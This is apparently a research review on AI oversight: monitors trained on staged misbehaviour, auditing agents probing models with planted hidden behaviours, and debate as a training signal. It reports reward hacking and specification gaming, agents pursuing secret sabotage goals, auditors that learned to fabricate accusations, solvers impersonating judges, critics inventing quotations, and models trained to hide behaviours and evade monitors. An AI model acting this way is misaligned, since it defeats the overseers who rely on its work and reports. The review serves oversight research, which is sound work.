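OpenAI now uses AI code review on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a check on AI-written code that may contain severe bugs, accidental or intentional. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works significantly better when it can read the whole repository, not just the changed lines.

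OpenAI's code reviewer is built on the company's coding models, including GPT-5-Codex, which the programmer Simon Willison describes as specifically trained for code review. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI's developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms and developers would keep trusting it. A comment that leads to a change was probably useful, but the percentage doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed or how much planted bugs contributed to its training.

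OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small, fast critic model that scores everything a coding agent did during a session, not just the finished code.

The best catch rates on real bugs come from general models that researchers simply told to review code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs that people had confirmed and fixed back to the changes that introduced them. In their benchmark, CRBugBench, an agent reviews each of these changes without being told that it contains a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

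Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed and people discovered only later. The agents did considerably worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

The same project histories could provide training data. After basic filtering, the researchers had about 472,000 review comments from 106 repositories. They sampled 8,639, and an AI filter judged that 865 of those described real bugs. At that rate, the full collection would include about 47,000 comments describing real bugs, more than six times the number of human-written critiques behind CriticGPT. Developers who want examples of ordinary bugs may not need to plant them. But these histories probably contain very little deliberate sabotage by AI agents, so monitors still depend on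 staged cases.

### Training a monitor on 153,581 examples

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested whether a large set of easily made examples could teach a monitor to catch misbehaviour of other kinds. They first built a test of 3,010 cases, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless responses to the same tasks. It covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code. The cases came from existing datasets.
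- **Sycophancy and bias.** A model first answered a question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after the researchers added a misleading hint, such as a user's claim to be certain of it.
- **Specification gaming**, which means exploiting loopholes in a task or its scoring, and includes reward hacking. The researchers added temptations to ordinary tasks, for example by telling a model that the system would trust its own report of whether the tests had passed. Two reviewers had to agree that it had gamed the task.

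Among 22 existing models tested as monitors, those with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms. Changing the instructions often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence cut its miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 50%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on up to 153,581 examples. Training on unsafe code cut the miss rate for unsafe code from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03, but raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the full set also raised it, to 0.70. The full set apparently contained no specification gaming, since the paper describes that behaviour as unseen.

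One likely reason is that insecure code and code that games its tests have different symptoms. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers may have no security holes, so a monitor that has learned to associate misbehaviour with insecure code will miss it.

The miss rates make the training look worse than it was, however. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and published its false alarm rates as well:

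| Training | Gaming in code, missed | Gaming in code, false alarms | Gaming in question answering, missed | Gaming in question answering, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 37% | 13% |
| Unsafe code | 90% | 1.0% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Sycophantic answers | 15% | 79% | 12% | 21% |
| Everything | 78% | 0.7% | 42% | 0.9% |

Before training, the monitor barely distinguished gamed code from harmless code, flagging 57% of gamed cases and 47% of harmless ones. After training on all the training data, it flagged 22% of gamed cases and 0.7% of harmless ones. If one case in 100 were gamed, the share of its flags that were correct would rise from about 1% to 24%. For question answering, that share would rise from 5% to 39%, and the monitor would still catch almost as many gamed cases as before.

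So part of the apparent failure is that the monitor became much more reluctant to flag anything. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell how well it would have done at a lower threshold. The new false alarm rates are also imprecise, because the whole test has only 438 harmless cases for specification gaming, and 0.7% of those would be three.

A change of threshold can't explain all of the damage, though. After training on unsafe code, the 8-billion-parameter model missed more sycophantic answers to questions (71%, up from 60%) and also raised more false alarms (9%, up from 5%).

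### Small models, narrow data or the wrong method

The failure could have been due to the models' size. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern as the smaller one, but both are small by current standards.

Ferrao and Kumar (2026) had much better results with a model of the same size in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*. They trained monitors with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters on 7,836 transcripts from five sources, about a twentieth as many examples as in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. In the harmful transcripts, agents pursued a secret goal alongside their normal task. The researchers tested the monitors on six benchmarks not used in training. Each monitor's score is its average catch rate at false alarm rates between 0% and 20%, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1.

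Training on staged examples raised the smaller monitor's score from 0.618 to 0.770 and the larger one's from 0.890 to 0.951, so such examples can help even a small monitor in new settings. But the larger monitor scored higher before this training than the smaller one did after it, so what a monitor had already learned may matter more than the staged examples.

The type of training label also affected the small monitor's performance. Ferrao and Kumar had a stronger model, Kimi K3, estimate the probability that each transcript was harmful, and trained their monitors to match those estimates. A probability of 60% marks a case as borderline, which a yes-or-no label can't do. The small monitor averaged 0.792 when trained on probabilities and 0.716 when trained on yes-or-no labels, before the researchers compressed it to run faster, so some of its skill came from Kimi K3's judgement. The large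 monitor did about equally well with either.

The researchers discarded 852 transcripts on which Kimi K3's classification differed from the known label. This filtering improved the small monitor's results in one test, but it probably also removed some of the sabotage that Kimi K3 couldn't detect. Kimi K3 classified these transcripts without access to the agents' plans, so its mistakes could shape the training set, which Storf and colleagues had tried to avoid.

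Narrow training data seems to explain the most. The six benchmarks used new tasks and environments, but most of the attacks hid a harmful goal behind an ordinary task, as in training. Ferrao and Kumar also tested their monitors on a different kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking. Fifteen models had attempted programming problems with ambiguous instructions and visible tests, and some had written the expected test outputs into their code. The larger monitor flagged 28% of these 124 reward hacks, and the smaller one flagged 2%. The larger monitor also flagged 1.1% of legitimate attempts.

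More than half of the reward hacks came from a single problem and were unusually hard to judge, because the agents had added the sample output to a correct program that still worked on every input. The larger monitor flagged only 3% of these, but 60% of the reward hacks on the other problems. Its training clearly carried over to some extent, but not enough to make it reliable.

Storf and colleagues also found that lessons from invented transcripts carried over to new environments. They used their 2,000 transcripts to choose among 15 sets of instructions for existing models, then tested the resulting monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working on real computers. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the same scale. Searching longer for better instructions mostly gave no further improvement, and neither did fine-tuning a model on all 2,000 transcripts in a small trial.

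Artificial data was probably not the main cause of this limit. When Storf and colleagues chose and refined the instructions using 1,000 transcripts from the test environments themselves, the monitor scored only 0.81. Their search wasn't very extensive, but the result suggests that more realistic examples wouldn't have helped much. The monitors saw only the agents' actions, and some actions may be too ambiguous to judge without knowing why the agent took them.

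All the harmful test transcripts in that study were staged too, because the researchers had told the agents to pursue the secret goals. The researchers also left out the roughly 49% of attempts in which the agent failed to achieve its goal. A monitor in real use needs to catch failed attempts as well, for the reason *hacktrace* gives.

The clearest evidence that training on staged misbehaviour transfers to unstaged misbehaviour comes from agents that report themselves. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6% across 15 unfamiliar environments. The agents were trained on misbehaviour that the researchers had requested, but they also learned to report misbehaviour that nobody had requested. This transfer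 may be harder to achieve with a separate monitor, because it has to infer the agent's intentions from the transcript.

### Staged and natural cases compared

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared staged and natural cases in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI monitors to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as leaked answers. For example, an agent might be able to read the solution in a file and skip the work.

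The researchers found few clear flaws in their ordinary transcripts, so they created more by changing the tasks and the agents' instructions. In one version, they gave the agents the correct solution. The agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes even failing the task, so most transcripts contained no clear sign of a leak. In another version, the researchers told the agents to make the leak obvious, for instance by announcing that they had the answer. The monitors almost always flagged these transcripts, but the behaviour in them was much less realistic.

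The monitors were much worse at spotting natural leaks. People found a clear leak in 32 of 298 ordinary transcripts, and monitors built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 53% and 47% of those. On transcripts set aside for the final test, they caught about 70% and 42%. Testing only on the announced leaks would have made the monitors look nearly perfect.

The comparison isn't exact, since people sometimes disagreed about whether a natural case was a real leak, but it shows why realistic staging is difficult. An agent left to act normally may not misbehave, and misbehaviour that researchers force may be too easy to spot.

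Instructed agents can also give themselves away through careless comments in their code. Storf and colleagues found that their best monitors sometimes relied on such comments to catch sabotage, such as a remark about keeping a change "subtle". An agent with its own reasons for hiding something might not write such comments. The monitors often failed when the agent had a plausible technical excuse or openly described a suspicious action as harmless.

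### What a larger staged dataset can fix

A larger dataset helps most with tricks that the model writing the examples rarely uses. If it uses a trick once in 10,000 transcripts, a set of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of containing it, while a set of 150,000 would contain it about 15 times. More harmless examples can also help a monitor raise fewer false alarms.

But a larger dataset can't supply a trick that the model never uses. Suppose a share $c$ of real misbehaviour resembles the training examples. If a monitor catches a share $a$ of those cases and a share $b$ of the rest, then

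$$\text{overall catch rate} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

The 8-billion-parameter monitor trained on unsafe code caught 99.7% of unsafe code and 10.1% of gamed code. If real misbehaviour were split evenly between the two, it would catch 55% overall. More examples of unsafe code could directly add at most 0.15 percentage points to that overall rate, because the monitor already catches almost all unsafe code. Training on the full set raised the catch rate for gamed code to 22.1%, which would add 6 points overall, even though that set apparently contained no gaming. Examples of gaming would probably add much more.

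Developers therefore gain more from new kinds of misbehaviour than from more examples of familiar kinds. Storf and colleagues found that their comparisons between sets of instructions changed little after about 1,000 examples. Models can produce thousands of variations on a trick from a description, so people are more useful for inventing new tricks and studying real incidents for ones nobody had thought of.

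Natural cases are also more valuable for testing than for training, because only they can show whether a monitor works on misbehaviour that nobody staged. Mohl and colleagues used staged cases only to develop their monitors, and measured performance on natural ones. They wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw for this measurement, but found only ten of the flaw in which broken software spoils a test. The better of their two monitors caught an estimated 74% of these, but with so few cases, the true figure could be from 42% to 100%.

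## Training auditors on models with hidden behaviours

Researchers train an auditor by planting a hidden behaviour in a target model and rewarding the auditor for finding it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists experiment on.

### How an audit becomes a training task

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that auditing games with human players can't provide much data, because auditors who know the answer can't play the same game again and there are too few experts for large trials. An AI auditor can start afresh as often as its developers like. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents on a game that human teams had already played, in which they had to discover a model's hidden goal. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to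 42%.

Rosu and Wang turned this kind of game into a training task for Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They write a hidden behaviour into the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts.
2. The auditor gets a scenario and questions the target over many turns, adjusting its approach to the replies.
3. A judge scores the investigation, with the planted behaviour as the correct answer.
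4. The score serves as the auditor's reward in reinforcement learning.

Creating a new target takes a paragraph of text instead of a training run. The design also doesn't need humans to label individual audits, and Rosu and Wang don't mention any such labels when they describe the training.

One of their rewards came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The user gives Petri a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model invents the details, talks to the target and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 situations.

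### Rewards that auditors learned to hack

Rosu and Wang first rewarded auditors according to how concerning their transcripts looked, using a score derived from Petri. The targets were production models with no planted behaviours. An honest auditor probably had little to report about them, so manufacturing something alarming was an easier way to score well.

They then planted hidden behaviours in the targets and switched to an all-or-nothing reward. This time the auditors learned to state conclusions they hadn't established. If every target has a hidden behaviour, an auditor loses no reward by guessing what it is, and the guess might be right.

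The researchers had a model summarise the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped the summaries. The auditor with the all-or-nothing reward had become aggressive and manipulative. The one rewarded for producing concerning transcripts pressed its targets to confess, or failed in more basic ways.

Auditors were harder to corrupt when the judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. An unsupported accusation probably looks weak next to an investigation with evidence. The comparison also removes some luck, because neither auditor can gain an advantage by drawing an easier target.

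Comparisons weren't enough to keep false alarms low. Rosu and Wang also had to train the auditor on harmless targets, which made up half of each batch in their best version. That auditor learned to run something like controlled experiments. It varied the framing of its questions and treated the replies as data, whereas the failed versions had pressed their targets to confess.

After three passes through the training data, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, which rates how good an investigation was. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, scored 68.0. The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for false positive calibration, which rates how well it avoids accusing harmless targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, generated about 2,100 conversations with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. If a score of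 99.6 means that the auditor wrongly accused 0.4% of harmless targets, about eight of those conversations would contain a false accusation, and a person could easily read eight transcripts.

The auditor's realism score, which rates how closely an audit resembles ordinary use, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although Rosu and Wang didn't reward realism separately. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript, and count how often it mistakes the audit for the real one. A perfect imitation would score 50%. If Rosu and Wang's score works the same way, a judge could still pick out the trained auditor's transcripts 86% of the time.

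Realism may be easier to improve with better materials than with more training. When Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to borrow from, its score on reward hacking scenarios went from 4.6% to 32.8%. But these materials didn't help with a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation itself looked like a test.

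The harmless targets have nothing planted in them, but they still have whatever faults their ordinary training produced. Treutlein and colleagues used two such models as harmless comparisons, and both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. One gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. If an auditor lost reward during training for reporting a real fault like this, it could learn to ignore problems that nobody planted.

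### AuditBench

A target that hides a behaviour because of instructions in its system prompt may be easier to expose than one that acquired the behaviour in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Others include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

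The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents then gave responses admitting to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.

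The next step was to train the target models not to confess, also in two ways. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the replies without the secret. Some targets only learned to imitate the rewritten replies. Others also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which brought confession rates down to about 2% and 1%. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

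The auditor was an ordinary Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the target and sometimes had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. It audited every target 16 times with each tool:

| Extra tool | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
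| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's replies begin, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Petri's result is partly due to its built-in situations, which mostly offered chances for serious sabotage, something few of the planted behaviours involve. The researchers also used the first version of Petri.

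The type of target model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, auditors found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess it. On models that had learned it from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess it, auditors found it in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

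Many failures came from using good evidence poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation without a helper model, the auditor never tried it. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and many followed up on what Petri had flagged as suspicious. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

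Practice against known answers might correct habits like these. Rosu and Wang report that their auditor's skill carried over to AuditBench's targets, even though it had trained in different software and only on system prompts. This transfer is stronger evidence than the auditor's audit quality score, because the auditor could have improved that score by learning what the judge scores highly.

However, AuditBench measures only whether one of ten guesses is right, and every target model has a hidden behaviour. An auditor that made nine false accusations alongside the correct one would get full marks, so a good score doesn't show that an auditor can avoid accusing harmless models.

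### Planted and natural behaviours

Planting a hidden behaviour can leave traces because it concentrates training on one thing, whereas ordinary training teaches a model thousands of things at once. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 altered models with their originals. The internal activity of the two versions differed even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and the difference often pointed to the planted subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

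Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried a more realistic way of planting hidden behaviours. They gave models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that a given quirk showed up about equally often in each version of the model. Models that acquired the quirk during their normal preference training were often harder to read with interpretability tools than models that acquired it afterwards. The tools generally did even worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another altered model. If natural misbehaviour resembles these harder cases, tests on standard planted models exaggerate how well these tools work.

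AuditBench's models may also give away too much in conversation. Arcadia Alignment's *Your model organisms might be fried* examined smaller, Qwen-based versions that had learned their behaviours from documents. In 15.2% of 18,584 replies, the models mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those presented the hidden behaviour as documented fact. Such leaks made up about 3% of all replies, so an auditor that collected 100 replies would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one such leak. But Arcadia ran the models without the system prompt that AuditBench uses, and one of AuditBench's creators replied that the benchmark's main results all came from the Llama versions.

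Planting can also make a model unrealistically hard to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked at models with a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons at all when asked to explain its choice. The paper's remedy is to average the altered model's weights with the original's:

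$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

At $q = 1$ the model keeps all the planted behaviour and all the damage. Lowering $q$ makes the model more like the original but weakens the behaviour, so developers look for a value that preserves enough of the behaviour and enough of the original model.

The post *Three types of model organism* classes AuditBench's targets as worst cases, meant to be harder to audit than any real model, so that a method that works on them should also work in practice. Training the targets not to confess does make them harder to audit, but the traces and leaks make them easier, and I don't think anyone can currently say which effect is larger. One commenter on the post argued that models with planted behaviours can show that a failure is possible but can never rule one out.

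Rosu and Wang use system prompts to give their training targets hidden behaviours, which avoids some of these problems because the models' weights don't change. But the prompt describes the hidden behaviour, and a clever question might get the target to reveal part of that text. An unwanted behaviour that comes from ordinary training may not be described anywhere in the model, so the auditor has to infer it from what the model does. Pressing the model to reveal the behaviour would not work in that case, but the controlled experiments that the best auditor learned to run still should.

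### What the small auditor's success shows

Haiku 4.5 matched Opus 4.6 at auditing, which is good evidence that developers can improve a model's auditing skill by training it on specialised data. The data were also cheap and required no records of human audits, so the shortage of human oversight data looks much less serious for this kind of work than it did from the earlier counts.

The comparison is weaker evidence about how far the method can go. Opus 4.6 didn't have the training and would probably improve with it. A developer could repeat the training on each new model, which might keep auditors ahead of general progress, but one result can't show whether the advantage would last as the targets become more capable. Someone also has to keep thinking of new kinds of behaviour to plant, as with staged transcripts.

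It is still unclear whether the trained auditor can outperform people. Three of the four human teams succeeded in the hidden-goal game, which is a fairly high standard.

A complete audit also requires combining evidence from many conversations. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to conceal it, and mixed them with the two harmless models. A researcher who read the automated auditor's reports and some of its transcripts identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

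Better questioning wouldn't have fixed that. Developers could train auditors in the same way to write the final report, since they know which models are saboteurs, but practice would take far more conversations. If each case required 2,100 conversations, a thousand cases would require 2.1 million.

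## Debate as a substitute for expert labels

Debate is meant for cases where nobody already knows the answer, which planted behaviours can't cover. Two models argue over a question that the judge might get wrong alone, and the judge only has to decide which of them is right. If this works, verdicts from ordinary people or weaker models could replace labels from scarce experts.

### How a debate works

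Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having both debaters offer an answer. Later experiments mostly use a simpler version:

1. One model, the solver, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the critic, attacks the answer. It can be a copy of the solver.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right.
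4. Whatever one side gains in reward, the other loses, and reinforcement learning makes both better at winning.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A solver submits a large change to a program. The critic objects that one function returns the wrong value, and the solver defends it by citing a library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change, whereas an expert reviewer would have to read all of it.

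Debate could therefore reduce the need for expert labels, because each verdict takes less expertise and a model could learn to give most of the verdicts in place of people. Irving and colleagues expect such a model to need less training data than the debaters, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

The method also relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test. In their first experiment, a judge model had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. But the liar couldn't misreport a pixel, and liars have more freedom in most real arguments.

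### What perfect debaters could prove

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. Suppose the judge can run any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one model supplies evidence that the judge can check, the judge can also answer those in NP. In a debate, the two sides alternate, and the first debater wins if

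$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Here $q$ is the question, each $x$ is a statement, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can open with a statement that leaves it another good statement to make whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the judge agrees. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, some judge of this kind would reach the right answer if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took.

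For example, suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{100}$. Checking every number would take about $10^{30}$ tests, so the debater also states how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. They split it the same way, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

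The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the last small question wrong. Training would also have to find perfect or near-perfect play. For these reasons, Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. They also worry that a person who already believes a false claim might reject a sound rebuttal.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

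Unlimited computing power matters in the prime-counting debate because an opponent that can't count the primes in either half can only guess which half contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem also arises in ordinary arguments. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater repeatedly adds a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten independent subclaims, the chance that all are true is one in 1,024, so the honest debater can be almost certain that the argument contains an error without knowing where.

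A dishonest argument can be so long that its one false step is hard to find. Honest arguments can be just as long and also depend on every step, so when one side calls an argument sound and the other says it contains an error somewhere, the judge may not be able to tell who is right. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten at random will find it only 1% of the time, and a judge who could check nearly every step wouldn't need a debate. Barnes and Christiano call such dishonest arguments "obfuscated arguments" and had no remedy for them.

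Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

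Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

so hiding the error no longer helps. The proof shows that an estimator can do this, on average, against any dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's.

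The method also rejects some good arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion much. If every probability shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of a different conclusion must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$ for some modest number $\rho$. For example, when two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho=4$. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has $\rho=1{,}000$.

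Even for stable arguments, the guarantee is small. With $d$ levels of subclaims, the honest prover's average payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho=4$ and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change the payoff by up to 1. Real debates might do better, but a training signal near the minimum would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou made the first complete attempt to train language models with this protocol. They describe misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

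### Training on mathematics without the answers

The clearest evidence that debate can replace labels in training comes from Google DeepMind. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported what its title says, but its debaters sometimes had to defend answers they had not chosen. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the solver choose its own answer and measured whether those answers improved. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.)

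The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The solver and the critic were the same model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it couldn't learn during training. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the held-out problems. The solver's score started slightly below that and soon passed it.

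For each attempt, the judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only what they chose to present. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but used them only to measure the results, not in debate training.

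They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the same judge scored the solver's work without a critic. In the other, the solver was rewarded for matching the true answer, which gives an approximate upper bound on performance.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

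Before rounding, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

so debate provided almost half the benefit of having the answers. The 45% is a rough figure because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were really 75.9%, the lower bound that Kenton and colleagues give, the same two-point gain would be 66% of the gap. They also warn that their statistics are overconfident, because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

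After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. A developer without the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

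Some simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions sped up reward hacking, although comparisons had made Rosu and Wang's auditors harder to corrupt. Rosu and Wang's judge knew the planted behaviour, whereas the judge here had to work out which solution was right. In preliminary tests, debating against a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

The experiment provides less evidence about a model that is already inclined to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction and accuracy recovered. That is a mild test, because the solver had nothing to gain from following the instruction. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

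### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic was added to catch the solver's tricks, but it could also use tricks of its own. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because a solver that loses whatever it writes can't learn which of its solutions were right.

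Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. All three limits worked about equally well. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which is useful, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and emphatic language. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution meant losing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

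A developer who wanted to keep the critic as an overseer would need to be more careful, because the critic would raise false alarms about good work. Short critiques are also a poor fit for some oversight tasks. Pointing out that an agent commented out an assertion takes few words, but explaining how a series of research choices adds up to sabotage might take more than 150.

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to fool. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often fooled it by inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

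The judge may also limit how much an honest critic can achieve. In a separate test, the researchers trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or that its verdicts were too hard to change. If so, raising the limit will require improving the judge as well as the critic.

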